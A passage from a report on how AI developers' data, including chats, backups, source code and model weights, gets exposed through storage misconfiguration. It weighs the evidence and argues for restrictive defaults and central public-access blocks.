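| Anthropic's 2025 measures | Main subject | Not the main aim | Some measures help |
| EU AI Act and code | Detailed measures for unreleased weights | Less detailed | Named in the Act |
| US-led data guidance | Not the main aim | Main subject | Covered indirectly |

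None of these documents sets out all five controls together. A developer could follow the stricter rules for its most valuable weights and still leave users' chats in a publicly accessible storage bucket. The incidents in the earlier table exposed chats, personal documents, backups, drafts and source code, but no report of them mentions the exposure of an unreleased frontier model's weights. Developers may protect such weights better, or there may be no such reports because few companies have any.

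### How good the evidence is

Adoption rates don't show how many exposures a control prevented. A company can turn on a public-access block for 99% of its storage buckets and keep its most sensitive files in the other 1%.

Most of the figures come from companies that sell security products, which affects what was counted but doesn't make the figures wrong. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, a virtual private network company, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which 2% had an authentication gate. The researchers counted only exposed endpoints, so the figure can't show what share of all AI servers lack protection. Counts of public apps have a similar limit, since many of those apps are supposed to be public.

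The incidents that reach the news are also a biased sample. Outsiders revealed all six in the table. If a CSPM product finds an open bucket and an engineer closes it an hour later, the company has little reason to announce it, so news reports understate how often the controls work. They also leave out exposures that only a criminal has found.

Statements that nobody misused the data deserve some caution. Cybernews found no sign of malicious access at 302.ai, but an outside researcher can't normally see who else downloaded a file. Without detailed storage logs, the owner may not know either.

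Developers could produce better evidence from their own records. They could take a random sample of the requests that a public-access block refuses and ask the owners whether the files were private. They could also make test buckets public and measure how long their staff take to respond. Developers could publish the results with little risk if they left out names and locations.

### Simple defaults and fast-moving research

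There is a strong case that default settings largely determine whether data is exposed. The AI chat app Chat & Ask AI used Google's development platform Firebase, whose default settings made it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user and reach stored data, according to 404 Media. A researcher, Harry, gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that he found the same flaw in 103 of 200 iOS apps. It's unlikely that 103 teams independently made an unusual mistake. The app's developer fixed all its apps within hours of Harry reporting the flaw, which suggests that better settings would have taken it little effort.

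A permissive default exposed Anthropic's draft announcements, and public buckets became rarer on Azure after Microsoft tightened its default. Restrictive defaults protect teams that have no security staff, and they still apply when an agent creates a bucket outside working hours.

The opposing case is that researchers keep working in ways the defaults don't cover. Microsoft's storage account was private, but the team created a link to share models. DeepSeek's logs were in a database, and Anthropic's source code went out in a software package. Each new tool has its own settings, and staff may start using it months before the security team hears about it. Attackers can also move faster. Nolan points out that AI coding tools can search for exposed files and spot naming patterns that a person might miss.

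But some of these mistakes have little to do with AI research. Nolan reports that Apple released a redesigned App Store website in late 2025 with its debugging files active, so anyone with a browser could read the site's code. The Claude Code leak was a similar packaging mistake.

The two arguments mostly concern different situations. Private defaults work well for most checkpoints, logs and backups, because nobody outside needs access to them, but they work badly when someone has a real reason to share, because that person will look for a way around them. For a developer with limited time, the sensible order is to block public access centrally, provide a quick approved way to share files, and then search from outside for anything still exposed.
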